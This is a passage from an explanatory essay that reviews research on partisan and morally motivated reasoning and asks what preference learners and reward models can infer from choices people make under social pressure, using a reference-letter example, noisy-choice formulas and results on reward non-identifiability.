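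Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres, in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, came somewhat closer to answering this question by manipulating political motives directly. In two experiments, they told people to evaluate arguments about climate change in a partisan way. More sophisticated thinkers did not become more polarised and, if anything, became less so. They also surveyed Americans about 17 scientific claims that people expected to be politically divisive, and found surprisingly little disagreement between the parties on most of them. Climate change, which this research often uses, is an unusually partisan topic.

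### Right answers for the wrong reasons

People may answer correctly more often when they like the result without reasoning any better. McKenna and Dunning (2024), in *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence*, examined the reasons that participants gave. Across three studies with 2,799 people, participants reached the right conclusion more often when they welcomed the result, but for the wrong reasons. Liking the result didn't help them discover a valid statistical argument.

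This may explain why numeracy doesn't increase the bias. On Kahan's account, numerate people work through the ratios when they dislike the answer that a first glance suggests. If people instead accept any reason that supports the answer they like, they don't need to be good with numbers. Someone might reject the first-glance answer to the gun table because crime still fell in 75 cities, and so reach the correct conclusion without comparing the two groups of cities. McKenna and Dunning also found that statistical training did not reduce the bias.

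Making the correct answer easier to see reduces the bias more than training does. Gustafsson and colleagues first showed participants how to calculate the percentages, in a paragraph beside the table. Overall accuracy improved, but the bias fell only slightly. In a second experiment, they put the percentages in the table, and the bias fell substantially. Similarly, Yu and Opfer found that accuracy was 75% higher when they drew the proportions on number lines, whether or not the result suited a participant's politics. Many people evidently accept an unwelcome answer when they can see it without much effort, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are determined to protect their group regardless of the evidence.

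### Are both sides equally biased?

In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto and colleagues (2019) defend their meta-analysis of 51 experiments on a simpler form of bias. In each experiment, liberals and conservatives judged nearly identical information that the researchers had altered to favour one side or the other. For example, two versions of a study might describe the same methods but reach opposite conclusions about a policy. Both groups found the information more convincing when it favoured their own side, and to a similar degree.

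The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected that the experiments weren't a fair sample of politics, because researchers may have picked topics on which both sides were likely to show bias. Ditto and colleagues replied that the topics included abortion, immigration, welfare and global warming, and that most of the original researchers hadn't set out to compare the two sides, so they had little reason to favour a finding of equal bias. They conceded that nobody can define a representative sample of political topics, so the balance of bias could differ on other issues or at other times.

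Baron and Jost also raised the Bayesian objection. Ditto and colleagues answered that they had included only experiments where people rated the information itself, and excluded those that measured only people's general attitudes afterwards. They argue that someone who judges evidence solely by whether it fits their beliefs could never discover that they were wrong. That is true, but it can still be reasonable to give that fit some weight, as the appraisals example showed. Ditto and colleagues also asked 401 online workers whether results like these demonstrate bias, and report that ordinary people think they do. The survey is evidence of what people mean by bias, but it can't establish whether the participants in the experiments were reasoning badly.

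The finding that left and right are equally biased is better supported than the explanation for it. Briggs and colleagues' reanalysis upheld Guay and Johnston's conclusion that there is little difference between the two sides. But Ditto and colleagues say their results don't settle which side reasons better overall, because people can also be biased at other stages, such as when they decide what to read.

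### Paying people to be right

Some survey answers that look like biased reasoning may instead be expressive responding, which means giving an answer to show allegiance rather than to report a belief. A Republican who says that unemployment rose under a Democratic president may know that it fell and only want to express dislike of the president.

Economists and political scientists test for this by paying for correct answers, which gives people a reason to say what they believe. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues found in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015) that small payments for correct answers removed somewhat more than half of the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", about 80% of the gap disappeared. Prior, Sood and Khanna, in *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015), asked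 about economic conditions and found that payment removed roughly half of the gap.

Paying survey respondents for correct answers may not stop them from giving partisan ones unless "don't know" also pays. Suppose a question has four possible answers, a correct one pays $1, and a respondent gets 5 cents' worth of satisfaction from choosing the answer that flatters their party. If they think that answer has a 10% chance of being right and another has a 70% chance, the two are worth 15 and 70 cents to them, so they choose the second. But if they have no idea and give each answer a 25% chance, the flattering answer is worth 30 cents and the others 25, so they choose the flattering one. They would choose "don't know" instead if it paid 33 cents. Part of the partisan gap in an ordinary survey may therefore come from people who have no belief about the question.

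Payment is an imperfect test of whether people's unpaid answers were sincere. It might lead people to think harder, or to guess which answer the researchers consider correct, and either would shrink the gap even if the original answers had been sincere. Strong partisans may also value showing their loyalty more than the money, in which case some expressive responding would remain. The experiments suggest that allegiance and guesswork account for much of the gap in unpaid answers, but they don't show exactly how much.

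They also concerned facts that people recall, such as changes in unemployment, rather than data that people interpret on the spot. McKenna and Dunning tested whether expressive responding could explain answers to problems like Kahan's. They found that the reasons participants used in one scenario, good or bad, had some influence on their answers in the next. People who were only cheering for their side would have had no need to stick to a reason, so at least some participants seem to have been persuaded by their own arguments.

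### What a preference learner receives

People who rate a chatbot's answers on political topics are much like unpaid survey respondents, because they usually lose nothing by preferring a flattering answer to an accurate one. Suppose a developer asks annotators to choose between two summaries of the gun-ban study, one correct and one based on a first glance. Suppose they choose the correct one 55% of the time when they welcome the result and 46% of the time when they don't. That difference would be close to the one Stagnaro and colleagues found.

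If every annotator is on the same side, the majority will choose correctly when the result is welcome and wrongly when it isn't. A reward model trained on their choices would learn to favour false summaries of unwelcome research. Recruiting equal numbers from both sides removes the political slant, but annotators then choose the correct summary only 50.5% of the time, because people on both sides struggle with the arithmetic. The model would learn almost nothing about accuracy. Given what Gustafsson and colleagues found, showing annotators the percentages would probably help more than balancing their politics.

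A remark to an assistant is just as ambiguous. A user who writes that gun bans don't work may believe it on good evidence, may have misread a table, or may be showing which side they are on. In the last case, the remark is useful evidence of the user's loyalties but poor evidence of what they think bans do. The user might show less allegiance when talking privately to an assistant than when arguing in public, though the experiments with anonymous participants suggest that political leanings persist in private.

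A mistaken belief about national gun policy does almost no harm to the person who holds it, but a mistaken belief about whether to keep a loaded handgun in a house with children could be disastrous. Kahan's argument suggests that if people reason more carefully when they will bear the consequences, what a user decides about their own home should be a better guide to their beliefs than what they say about national gun laws. That decision might still reveal little about their views on those laws, since someone can lock up their own gun and oppose any law that would require them to.

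A learner can mistake a factual error for a value, as with the reference letter. A conservative who misreads the gun table and asks for help writing a letter against the ban may be trying to protect potential victims. A learner that assumed this person had read the table correctly would conclude that they were willing to accept more crime in exchange for the right to carry a gun.

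## Are socially driven resolutions mistakes, and do people stand behind them?

Suppose an assistant could show the writer of the reference letter that they were warm only because they expected their friend to think badly of them otherwise. The writer might be embarrassed and ask for a franker draft, or they might answer that people ought to care what their friends think. A resolution is a candidate for correction if the person disowns it, but it isn't obviously an error if they endorse it, even if it was socially driven.

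People can approve of their own bad reasoning, so endorsing a resolution doesn't prove that it was sound. But anyone who wants to correct a resolution that a person endorses needs a standard other than that person's own.

### The illusion of objectivity

Psychologists have usually assumed that people would disown their biases if they noticed them. On this view, people think only evidence should determine their factual beliefs, so they correct any bias they detect, and the biases that remain are ones they have missed. The result is an "illusion of objectivity". One sign of this illusion is the bias blind spot, the tendency to see more bias in others than in oneself. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) found strong evidence of this blind spot in two experiments covering 18 biases and 1,057 people.

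In *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) argue that moral biases are an exception. They call a belief biased if it depends on something unrelated to its accuracy, such as whether holding it would be disrespectful. They take no position on whether such a bias is wrong.

They began with two surveys, of 122 and 225 American adults, about claims such as that God exists, that people have free will and that genetically modified food is safe. Participants rated how well their own evidence supported each claim. In one survey, participants did this by imagining what a perfectly objective listener would conclude after hearing everything they could say. They then reported whether they believed the claim and how justified they felt. They also rated the moral benefits of believing it, such as becoming a better friend or more useful to society,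 and the practical benefits, such as having an easier life or being better liked.

Participants mostly followed their evidence, believing 90% of the claims they thought it favoured and 17% of the others. But among the fifth of claims with the greatest moral benefits, they believed 43% of those their evidence didn't favour, and they rated their justification for these beliefs at 4.92 out of 7 on average. Some of these people thought the evidence was evenly balanced rather than against the claim, but even they were admitting that their belief went further than their evidence.

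Practical benefits didn't help predict what people believed once the researchers accounted for moral benefits. This matters for socially driven resolutions because the practical benefits included being liked. People seem more willing to stand behind a belief that makes them a good friend than one that makes them popular. But the surveys grouped the wish for approval with the wish for an easy life, so they can't separate the two.

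### Noticing a bias and approving of it

People might be wrong about what influences them, so Cusimano and Lombrozo next created a bias and checked whether people noticed it. They told each of 1,070 participants about one of two real studies of restaurant tipping in Houston in the 1990s. The studies used similar methods, but one found that white customers tipped more than other customers and the other found no difference. Some participants read the results, and others read only the methods and aims.

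Participants rated the study that found a racial difference lower when they knew the results (3.49 on a seven-point scale) than when they didn't (3.84). Their rating of the other study stayed at about 3.6. Prior beliefs probably don't explain the drop, because most people had little confidence in any view and, in a pilot study, tended to guess that a racial difference existed.

Participants seemed to know that their views about race had influenced them. Those who read about the racial difference rated the influence of their views about judging people by race at 4.24 out of 7, compared with 3.59 among those who read only the methods and aims of the same study. Their ratings for a similar concern about sex didn't rise, so they weren't simply claiming every admirable motive. Across all groups, 74% said their views about race had influenced them by the right amount.

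In another experiment, with 700 people, 70% accepted the study that found no racial difference and 53% accepted the one that found a difference. Those who didn't accept the difference thought that concern about disrespect had influenced them as much as it had influenced other participants, so the bias blind spot disappeared in this group. Those who did accept it thought others were more biased than they themselves were. This time 60% said they had given the concern the right weight.

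In the last experiment, 800 people each read one of two results from a Dutch study of 70 adolescents with gender dysphoria, which is distress about a mismatch between a person's gender identity and the sex recorded at their birth. After about two years of taking puberty blockers, the adolescents functioned better psychologically, but their dysphoria had not changed. Before reading, participants said how much they worried about wrongly concluding that such treatment helps, and about wrongly ruling it out.

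People who worried more about wrongly concluding that it helps were less likely to accept the improvement and more likely to accept the lack of change, even after the researchers accounted for participants' prior expectations. They also tended to name this worry as an influence. People with the opposite worry showed the opposite pattern. For each worry, more than three quarters of participants said they had given it the right weight.

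They may have had a point. Suppose someone thinks that wrongly accepting a treatment is three times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. If the probability that it works is p, the average harm is 3(1 − p) from accepting it and p from rejecting it, so they should accept it only if p is above 75%. Someone with the opposite priorities should accept it whenever p is above 25%. If both put the probability at 60%, they will reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and neither has made a mistake. However, this reasoning justifies different decisions more clearly than different beliefs, because both people could say that the probability is 60%.

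The approval rates probably overstate how many people endorse a bias, because someone who says that a moral concern barely influenced them, and that this was the right amount, counts as approving. Cusimano and Lombrozo partly answer this by showing that, in the tipping experiments, people in the groups with more bias approved of their reasoning about as much as everyone else. In the first tipping experiment, participants also saw a reminder of their moral view just before they were asked how much it had influenced them, which may have suggested an answer. The puberty-blocker experiment is more convincing on this point because participants could choose from several other explanations.

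Whether people endorse a bias may also depend on how it is described. In the trolley experiments by Uhlmann and colleagues, nearly everyone said that a victim's race shouldn't matter, yet liberals' answers depended on it. Those liberals might have disowned the influence if the researchers had described it as racial favouritism, but defended it if the researchers had described it as concern for a disadvantaged group.

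People also differ in which motives they accept. In a doctoral thesis, *Believe What You Will*, Jettinghoff (2025) asked participants what should guide factual beliefs. Many approved of letting social and emotional goals play a part, and approval was highest for moral goals. Only participants who approved of social and emotional bias showed a self-serving bias. But even the people most committed to evidence were more willing to count an anecdote as evidence when they had a moral motive. An assistant that points out a bias might therefore persuade some users to reconsider but tell others only what they already know.

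### A defence of protecting one's identity

The usual objection to identity-protective cognition is that the desire to defend a group would lead a person to the same belief whether or not it was true, which makes their reasoning less reliable. Flores (2025), in *Identity-protective reasoning*, replies that this assumes the available evidence is a good guide to the truth. When powerful groups have skewed the evidence against a marginalised group, a member who resists that evidence may form more accurate beliefs than a neutral observer.

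Flores gives the example of 19th-century doctors, who agreed that strenuous exercise such as long-distance running was very dangerous for women. Because women weren't allowed to enter races, there was little evidence against this view. A woman who simply followed the evidence would have believed the doctors, whereas one determined to defend women's abilities would have looked for flaws in their argument.

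A simplified example with invented numbers shows how one bias can cancel another. Suppose running is harmless to women, but each study has a 20% chance of wrongly finding harm. Out of 100 studies, 20 find harm and 80 don't. Journals publish every study that finds harm but only a quarter of the rest, so readers see 20 of each. A woman who wants running to be safe scrutinises the studies that found harm and dismisses three quarters of them. She is left with 5 that found harm and 20 that didn't, the same ratio as in all 100 studies.

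Now suppose that running is harmful, that 80 of 100 studies find this, and that journals publish all 100. If she again dismisses three quarters of the unwelcome studies, she will see 20 on each side and miss a danger that the evidence made clear. This habit helps her only when the published evidence is skewed against the conclusion she prefers, and she may not be able to tell whether it is.

Flores recognises this problem. Conspiracy theorists also think that powerful people have corrupted the evidence, and Flores accepts that people can't reliably use the defence to guide their own reasoning. The defence applies only if the evidence really is skewed, and only to people who use sound methods and would change their minds if the case against them became strong enough. It doesn't protect dominant groups, because their loyalties push them in the same direction as the skewed evidence. Flores also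 considers whether people could instead work out impartially how skewed the evidence is and discount it accordingly. That would be better, but it takes time and skill, and the signs that the evidence is skewed may themselves be hidden.

A second argument is that society as a whole may find the truth when groups stubbornly defend different views, much as opposing lawyers help a court. Flores cites an experiment using a logic puzzle that only 9% of people solve alone. After discussion, groups solved it every time, even though all their members had started with a wrong answer. This is good evidence for the value of discussion, but a logic puzzle is unlikely to threaten anyone's identity. People who distrust the other side may never have the discussion, and Flores agrees that the benefits depend on groups sharing their evidence.

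Brinkerhoff (2025), in *Not So Irrelevant*, takes a position between Flores and the usual objection. If someone's social identity shaped their belief, that is a reason to suspect an error, since they might have believed otherwise had they been born into another group. But it can also be a reason for confidence, because their social position may let them see things that others miss. Brinkerhoff concludes that people have to weigh the two case by case.

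The reference letter could be such a case. Suppose the friend is sixty, and the manager who wrote the critical appraisal routinely underrates older staff. A writer of the same age who resents the appraisal may judge the friend's work more accurately than an impartial reader would. Whether that is so depends on whether the manager was unfair, which an assistant couldn't discover by examining the writer's motives. Flores's defence applies to sincere beliefs, so it wouldn't help a writer who privately thinks the work was poor and praises it only to avoid the friend's anger.

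### Who decides what someone really wants?

According to *The True Self*, a research review by Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, people commonly distinguish a person's "true self" from more superficial parts of their character. Observers tend to assign to the true self whatever they consider good, which makes it hard to settle these cases by asking which choice reflects what the writer really wants.

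Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two well-known experiments from 2014, this time with 803 Americans. Participants read about people who had changed for better or worse, such as a neglectful parent who became loving or the reverse. They then said whether the change reflected the person's true self or their "surface self", which the researchers defined as things learned "from society or others". Participants attributed improvements to the true self more than deteriorations. The effect was about half the size of the original, but still large.

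The other experiment tested changes that liberals and conservatives judge differently. Participants were more likely to see the true self in changes that matched their own politics. This effect accounted for about 35% of the relevant variation in answers, compared with 4% in the original 2014 experiment.

The same thing happens when a person is torn. Strohminger and colleagues describe a conservative Christian man who is attracted to other men but believes homosexuality is a sin. Liberals tend to think the attraction belongs to his true self, while conservatives do not. People in Russia, Singapore and Colombia also tend to see the true self as good, and even misanthropes do. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, use this tendency to explain why observers' moral views affect what they think another person values and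 whether they think that person has shown weakness of will.

Social pressure is not a neutral test either. Strohminger and colleagues mention Sandy in the musical *Grease*, whose change from a wholesome girl into a leather-clad rebel looks like a performance for her peers. They also mention Scrooge, whose generosity seems to reveal his true nature, even though he became generous only after ghosts terrified him. People may notice outside pressure more readily when they dislike its result.

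This is a risk for anyone who designs an assistant to act on a user's authentic wishes. A developer who prizes honesty may see the candid letter as what the writer really wants and the warm one as a product of social pressure, while one who prizes loyalty may see the warmth as genuine and attribute any candour to fear of the employer. Both could sincerely believe they were respecting the writer. A preference learner trained on such judgments would probably learn the judges' values along with the user's.

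People apply the same idea to themselves, so a writer who says the warm letter "wasn't really me" may only mean that they disapprove of it. The remark is still useful because it shows one of the writer's own meta-preferences, whereas an observer's verdict may show only the observer's meta-preferences.

### Would people accept the verdict of reflection?

If observers can't reliably identify a person's real wishes, a process of reflection might do better, provided people would accept its results. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes, 2022) asked roughly 1,000 American workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, how society should settle moral disagreements. The options included democracy, debate between well-intentioned experts and thinking for a long time.

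In a longer account of the survey, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe report that participants on average agreed that each of seven such methods would produce good policy. They agreed more when they imagined a future society of brilliant, well-educated and well-meaning people. They agreed less when they had to suppose that the method had reached the opposite of their own view, but on average they generally still agreed. This was true even for views on abortion, for every method except relying on friends and family.

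Most participants, however, expected reflection to confirm their existing views. The more strongly they expected this, the more they tended to approve of a method, although the link was too weak to explain all of their approval. More than 80% also thought they were unlikely to change their minds about the survey's moral questions over the next ten years. Participants may have found it easier to say they would accept an unwelcome verdict because they didn't expect one.

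Hobbhahn and Landgrebe acknowledge that their sample didn't represent the American population and that people tend to agree with survey statements. In their follow-up survey, agreement also fell when the people making the decision held different moral or political views from the participant, and it fell much further when benevolent AI systems made the decision.

Both surveys also concerned public policy. A voter can accept losing a fair election without thinking they were wrong, and the writer of the letter could favour expert debate about abortion law but still resent an assistant that overruled them about a friend. A 2023 sequel, also called *Reflection mechanisms as an alignment target*, came closer to the writer's situation by asking another 1,000 Americans how a personal AI assistant should behave. One option was for the assistant to target idealised preferences by doing what it believed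 its users would do if they had a very long time to think. Options that involved reflection generally did better than those that didn't, but following the users' own values was also popular. Participants judged general instructions, not an assistant's changes to a letter they were about to send.

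## What can a learner recover from choices made under social pressure?

An assistant can treat value conflicts resolved under social pressure differently from others only if it can recognise them, and often its only evidence is what the user chose. Suppose someone who writes many references is candid in most of the confidential ones but warm in most of those a friend will read. A preference learner could detect this pattern, but it couldn't tell from the letters alone whether the writer feared the friend's disapproval, wanted to spare the friend's feelings, or made a mistake they would like to correct.

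### Adding an audience to the standard model

Most preference learners assume that people tend to choose the option they value more, but not every time. In the standard formula, the probability that a person chooses option A over option B is

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔU))

Here ΔU is how much more the person values A than B, and β measures how reliably their choices follow their values. Someone with a β of 0 chooses at random, while someone with a very high β almost always picks the option they value more. When β is 1, someone who values A one point more than B has a 73% probability of choosing A, the same probability that reward models use.

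In the reference-letter case, let A be the candid letter and B the warm one. A term for the audience can then be added to the writer's values:

ΔU = (honesty gain) − (loyalty cost) + λ · (audience present)

The last factor is 1 if the friend will read the letter and 0 if not, so λ is how much the appeal of candour changes when the friend will read it. Suppose β is 1, and the writer is candid in 70% of confidential letters and 30% of letters the friend will read. The formula then gives ΔU as the natural logarithm of the odds of candour, which is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, for confidential letters and ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.85, for the others. Subtracting the first value from the second gives λ, which is −1.69 when calculated from the unrounded values.

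A learner that doesn't record who will read each letter, and sees equal numbers of both kinds, finds that the writer is candid half the time. It infers a ΔU of 0, meaning that the writer is indifferent, and its predictions are off by 20 percentage points in both situations. If the friend were going to read nine in ten letters, 34% of the letters would be candid, and the learner would infer a preference for warmth (a ΔU of −0.66). The estimate therefore depends on which letters the learner sees, as well as on the writer.

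Recording the audience fixes this problem but leaves two others. A learner can infer from the writer's letters only the difference between the honesty gain and the loyalty loss, not the size of either, as with the two annotators who compared reference letters. The learner also can't separate β from ΔU, because the letters depend only on their product. If β were 2 and every value in the example were half as large, the letters would be the same.

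### Two explanations for the same letters

One explanation for the λ of −1.69 is that the writer fears the friend's disapproval, which would make the warm letters socially driven. Another, which would not, is that the writer cares about the friend's feelings, and a candid letter can hurt the friend only if the friend reads it. In that case the loyalty cost itself rises by 1.69 when the friend is a reader. Both explanations predict 70% candour in confidential letters and 30% in the others, so no number of such letters could distinguish them. A mixture would fit too, such as 0.69 from fear and 1 from concern.

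The formula can also be written as ΔU = −0.85 + 1.69 · (no audience), so it doesn't establish whether an audience distorts a private preference of +0.85 or privacy distorts a public preference of −0.85. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) rejects the idea that preferences exist before social influences act on them. It proposes that people construct their preferences from their memories, identity and social context. If the theory is right, +0.85 isn't the writer's true preference, though it still predicts what they will do when the friend won't read the letter.

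People readily infer such motives from a single choice. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) models how observers interpret contestants on the British game show *Golden Balls*. Two players secretly choose whether to split or steal a jackpot. They share it if both split and get nothing if both steal, but if only one steals, that player takes everything. In the anonymous version of the model, players care about money and about ending up ahead of or behind the other player. In the public version, they also care about what other people will infer about those motives.

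When observers learned that a player had chosen to split, they judged the player to be more averse to taking an unfair share and more concerned about looking greedy. The public model made similar inferences. Because the choice counted as evidence for both motives, judgments of their relative strength had to rest partly on prior beliefs about players. Houlihan and colleagues tested whether their model matched the observers' judgments, but they didn't test whether those judgments were accurate.

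### Goals and mistakes

A learner faces a more general problem if people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function, which represents what they want, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all their biases. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, one such planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. A learner therefore couldn't identify the reward function from behaviour alone, even if it knew what the person would do in every situation.

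Suppose the writer is always candid in confidential letters and always warm in letters the friend will read. The table shows three explanations for this pattern, where +1 means the writer wants to be candid and −1 means the writer wants to be warm.

| Explanation | Reward in confidential letters | Reward in letters the friend will read | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake under pressure | +1 | +1 | Picks the better letter in private and the worse one under pressure |
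| Considered choice | +1 | −1 | Always picks the better letter |
| Complete reversal | −1 | +1 | Always picks the worse letter |

All three produce exactly the same letters. If the writer is making a mistake under pressure, an assistant serving them should make the next letter the friend will read candid, but if the writer is making a considered choice, it should make the letter warm. The complete reversal is absurd, but the behaviour doesn't exclude it. The noisy-choice formula doesn't exclude it either, since a β of −1 and a ΔU of −0.85 also give 70% candour. Researchers exclude it by assuming that β is positive, which they can't learn from the choices themselves.

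Choosing the simplest explanation of people's behavior doesn't reliably reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations are useless. One is that people want to do exactly what they do and always succeed, which is the considered-choice explanation applied to everything. Another is that they want nothing and happen to behave as they do. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds very little to the program, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's goals from their opposites either.

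A realistic explanation would probably need a longer program, because it would have to specify each bias in detail. For example, it would have to include the fact that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and that they seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic program would be longer, but they don't prove it. Their results about simplicity also depend on using a programming language that can express operations like reversal briefly.

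Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She might want Bob's money and think her cards are probably better. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think his cards are better because he is playing confidently. These goals are opposites, but they lead to the same call. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the test most people would try, watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, works only because people already make many assumptions about how human behaviour relates to human wants.

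They call these normative assumptions, and they think people share enough of them to often agree about one another's motives. So people may still be able to know what the writer wants, but the theorem implies that a preference learner needs some assumptions it can't get from behaviour, and that whoever supplies them partly determines what the learner concludes.

### What added assumptions buy

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) assumes that people may have false beliefs and give in to temptation. It represents temptation by dividing the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the person would rather take $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the person plans to wait for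 the larger sum. On the thirtieth day, they change their mind and take the $100.

Evans and colleagues' model uses a person's choices to estimate preferences, beliefs and impatience together. In one example, someone eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. On the way to the café, they take a longer route that avoids a donut shop. A learner that ignored temptation would infer that they prefer donuts. The model instead gives a 59% probability that they prefer the café, because the detour makes sense for someone who expects to give in if they pass the donuts. When Evans and colleagues asked 50 people, 54% thought the person preferred the café, which is too close to half to strongly support the model's inference.

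Assumptions like these help only if they are roughly right. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners given the correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with learners that assumed the standard noisy-choice model. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the irrationality did. For example, a short-sighted person might head for a small reward because they don't look far enough ahead to consider a larger one. A learner that assumes they considered both will infer that the larger reward is worth little more to them than the small one.

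Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even a slightly wrong model of a person can, in the worst case, ruin the inference. When actions can vary continuously, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to what the learner's model predicts while their real reward function is very far from the one the learner infers. However, the person's action probabilities would have to differ from the model's for exactly those actions the learner observed, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

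They also prove a more encouraging result under a condition called strong log-concavity. In the letter example, this roughly requires that once a warm letter begins to lose its appeal as someone values honesty more, it never regains that appeal. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most a constant multiple of the average divergence between the model and the person's behaviour.

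The learner that ignores the audience underestimates the writer's private preference by 0.85 when λ is −1.69, by 0.44 when λ is half as large, and by 0.10 when λ is −0.2. Ignoring a weak audience effect therefore causes only a small error. But Hong and colleagues assume that a learner with the right model would find a unique answer, so their result can't help a learner distinguish fear of disapproval from concern for the friend's feelings.

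A developer might instead give less weight to choices that are likely to be biased. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a single β fits all human feedback, and reports that this improves reward learning even when biases are detected imperfectly. In the letter case, setting β to 0.1 for letters the friend will read and keeping it at 1 for confidential ones would move the pooled estimate of ΔU from 0 to about +0.75, which is close to the private value. But swapping the two settings would give −0.75, so the estimate depends on which letters the developer trusts.

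The same paper acknowledges that it is strange to claim to have recovered a preference other than the one a person expressed. It defends the practice by limiting it to situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people are less rational. Writing for an audience doesn't clearly qualify, because experiments show that audiences change people's answers but don't show that the private answers are better.

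### Watching and intervening

A learner that only watches a user's choices cannot detect some biases. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of winning, like slot machines. The learner sees the user's choices but not the outcomes. If a biased user fails to notice half of their wins, machines that win 80% and 40% of the time will seem to win 40% and 20% of the time. This user will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose machines do win 40% and 20% of the time, so the learner cannot tell the two apart, however long it watches.

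A learner can intervene to detect confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. Biechy and colleagues prove that this works if the user is confident enough about one machine and the learner makes that machine fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will eventually abandon the machine, while a biased one will probably keep playing. The test doesn't work on the user who misses half of their wins, because that user notices every failure and gives up just as an unbiased user would.

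An assistant could do something similar by showing several critical appraisals to a writer who thinks well of the friend's work. But the experiment in the proof relies on rigged failures. Inventing appraisals to test a user would be dishonest, and there may not be enough real ones.

### Estimating several motives at once

Richer models try to estimate several social motives together. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, studied games in which one person chooses between two ways of allocating points to themselves and someone else. Suppose the chooser gives both people 3 points instead of taking 4 and leaving the other person 1. They might value the other person's payoff or dislike inequality. Offering them a choice between 3 points each and an option that gives them 3 and the other person 5 would help separate these motives, because generosity favours the unequal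 option and dislike of inequality favours the equal one.

The model starts with a range of possible strengths for each motive. After every choice, it raises the probability of the strengths that made that choice likely and lowers the rest. Because payoffs vary randomly from 1 to 5 points, the motives favor different options in many of the choices. The model matched people's predictions of one another's choices better than non-Bayesian alternatives and models that sorted people into types.

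Stanley and colleagues compared 526 formulas for what people value, because leaving a motive out of a formula tends to make its effects look like those of another motive. If a formula has no term for generosity, for example, generous people will seem to dislike inequality. Their formulas deliberately leave out reputation and self-image, but participants met the same partners repeatedly and could see one another's choices, so some of what looks like generosity may have been concern about a partner's opinion.

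Most choosers gave some weight to a stranger's payoff, but about nine times as much to their own. They also disliked being ahead more than being behind, whereas observers initially expected the opposite. People's judgments of one another's motives are therefore an imperfect standard for a preference learner, though Evans and colleagues used them that way.

### The politeness model

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, built a model that does include a speaker's concern for their image. Suppose Bob recites a poem and asks Ann what she thought of it. Ann gives each possible reply a score, which is a weighted sum of three terms:

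- The informational term is the logarithm of the probability that Bob will assign to the poem's true quality after hearing the reply.
- The social term is the quality Bob will expect the poem to have, because a higher rating pleases him.
- The presentational term is the logarithm of the probability that Bob will assign to the mix of honesty and kindness Ann wants to project.

The model also subtracts a penalty for longer replies. In the model, Ann usually picks a reply with a high score, as in the noisy-choice formula. To test the model, Yoon and colleagues asked 202 people in the United States what Ann would say about work that she thought deserved between zero and three hearts. They told participants that Ann wanted to be informative, kind or both. Participants completed "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When the work was bad and Ann wanted to be both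 informative and kind, participants favoured indirect replies such as "It wasn't terrible".

The table shows how the model explains this for a poem that deserves no hearts. Bob's beliefs are invented, but the weights are Yoon and colleagues' estimates for speakers who wanted to be both informative and kind: 0.36 for information, 0.11 for kindness and 0.54 for self-presentation. The scores leave out the model's penalty for longer replies.

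| Reply | Bob's probability that it deserves no hearts | Hearts Bob expects | Bob's probability for the mix Ann wants to project | Score without self-presentation | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.03 | −1.27 |
| "It wasn't terrible" | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.40 | −0.41 | −0.91 |
| "It was amazing" | 0.10 | 2.3 | 0.10 | −0.58 | −1.82 |

The blunt reply scores best unless Ann also cares about self-presentation. In that case "It wasn't terrible" scores best, because it suggests that she cares about both honesty and Bob's feelings. This reply therefore gives a learner some evidence that Ann cares about her image, which a choice between candour and flattery would not.

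On a measure that penalises flexibility, the full model accounted for the answers at least 50,000 times better than any simpler version. But on a cruder measure, it explained 97% of the variation, while a version without kindness explained 96%. The estimated weights depended heavily on which terms the model included. For speakers who wanted to be informative and kind, the full model gave kindness a weight of 0.11 and information 0.36, but a version without self-presentation gave them 0.46 and 0.54. A learner that ignored people's concern for their image would have mistaken much of it for kindness.

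The participants imagined what Ann would say, so nobody's reputation was at stake. Replies like "It wasn't terrible" may also be too rare to help a learner much. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, collected 1,248 replies that people and language models wrote in their own words for the same scenarios. Only 527 judged the work with an adjective as the original experiment required, and 35 of those used negation.

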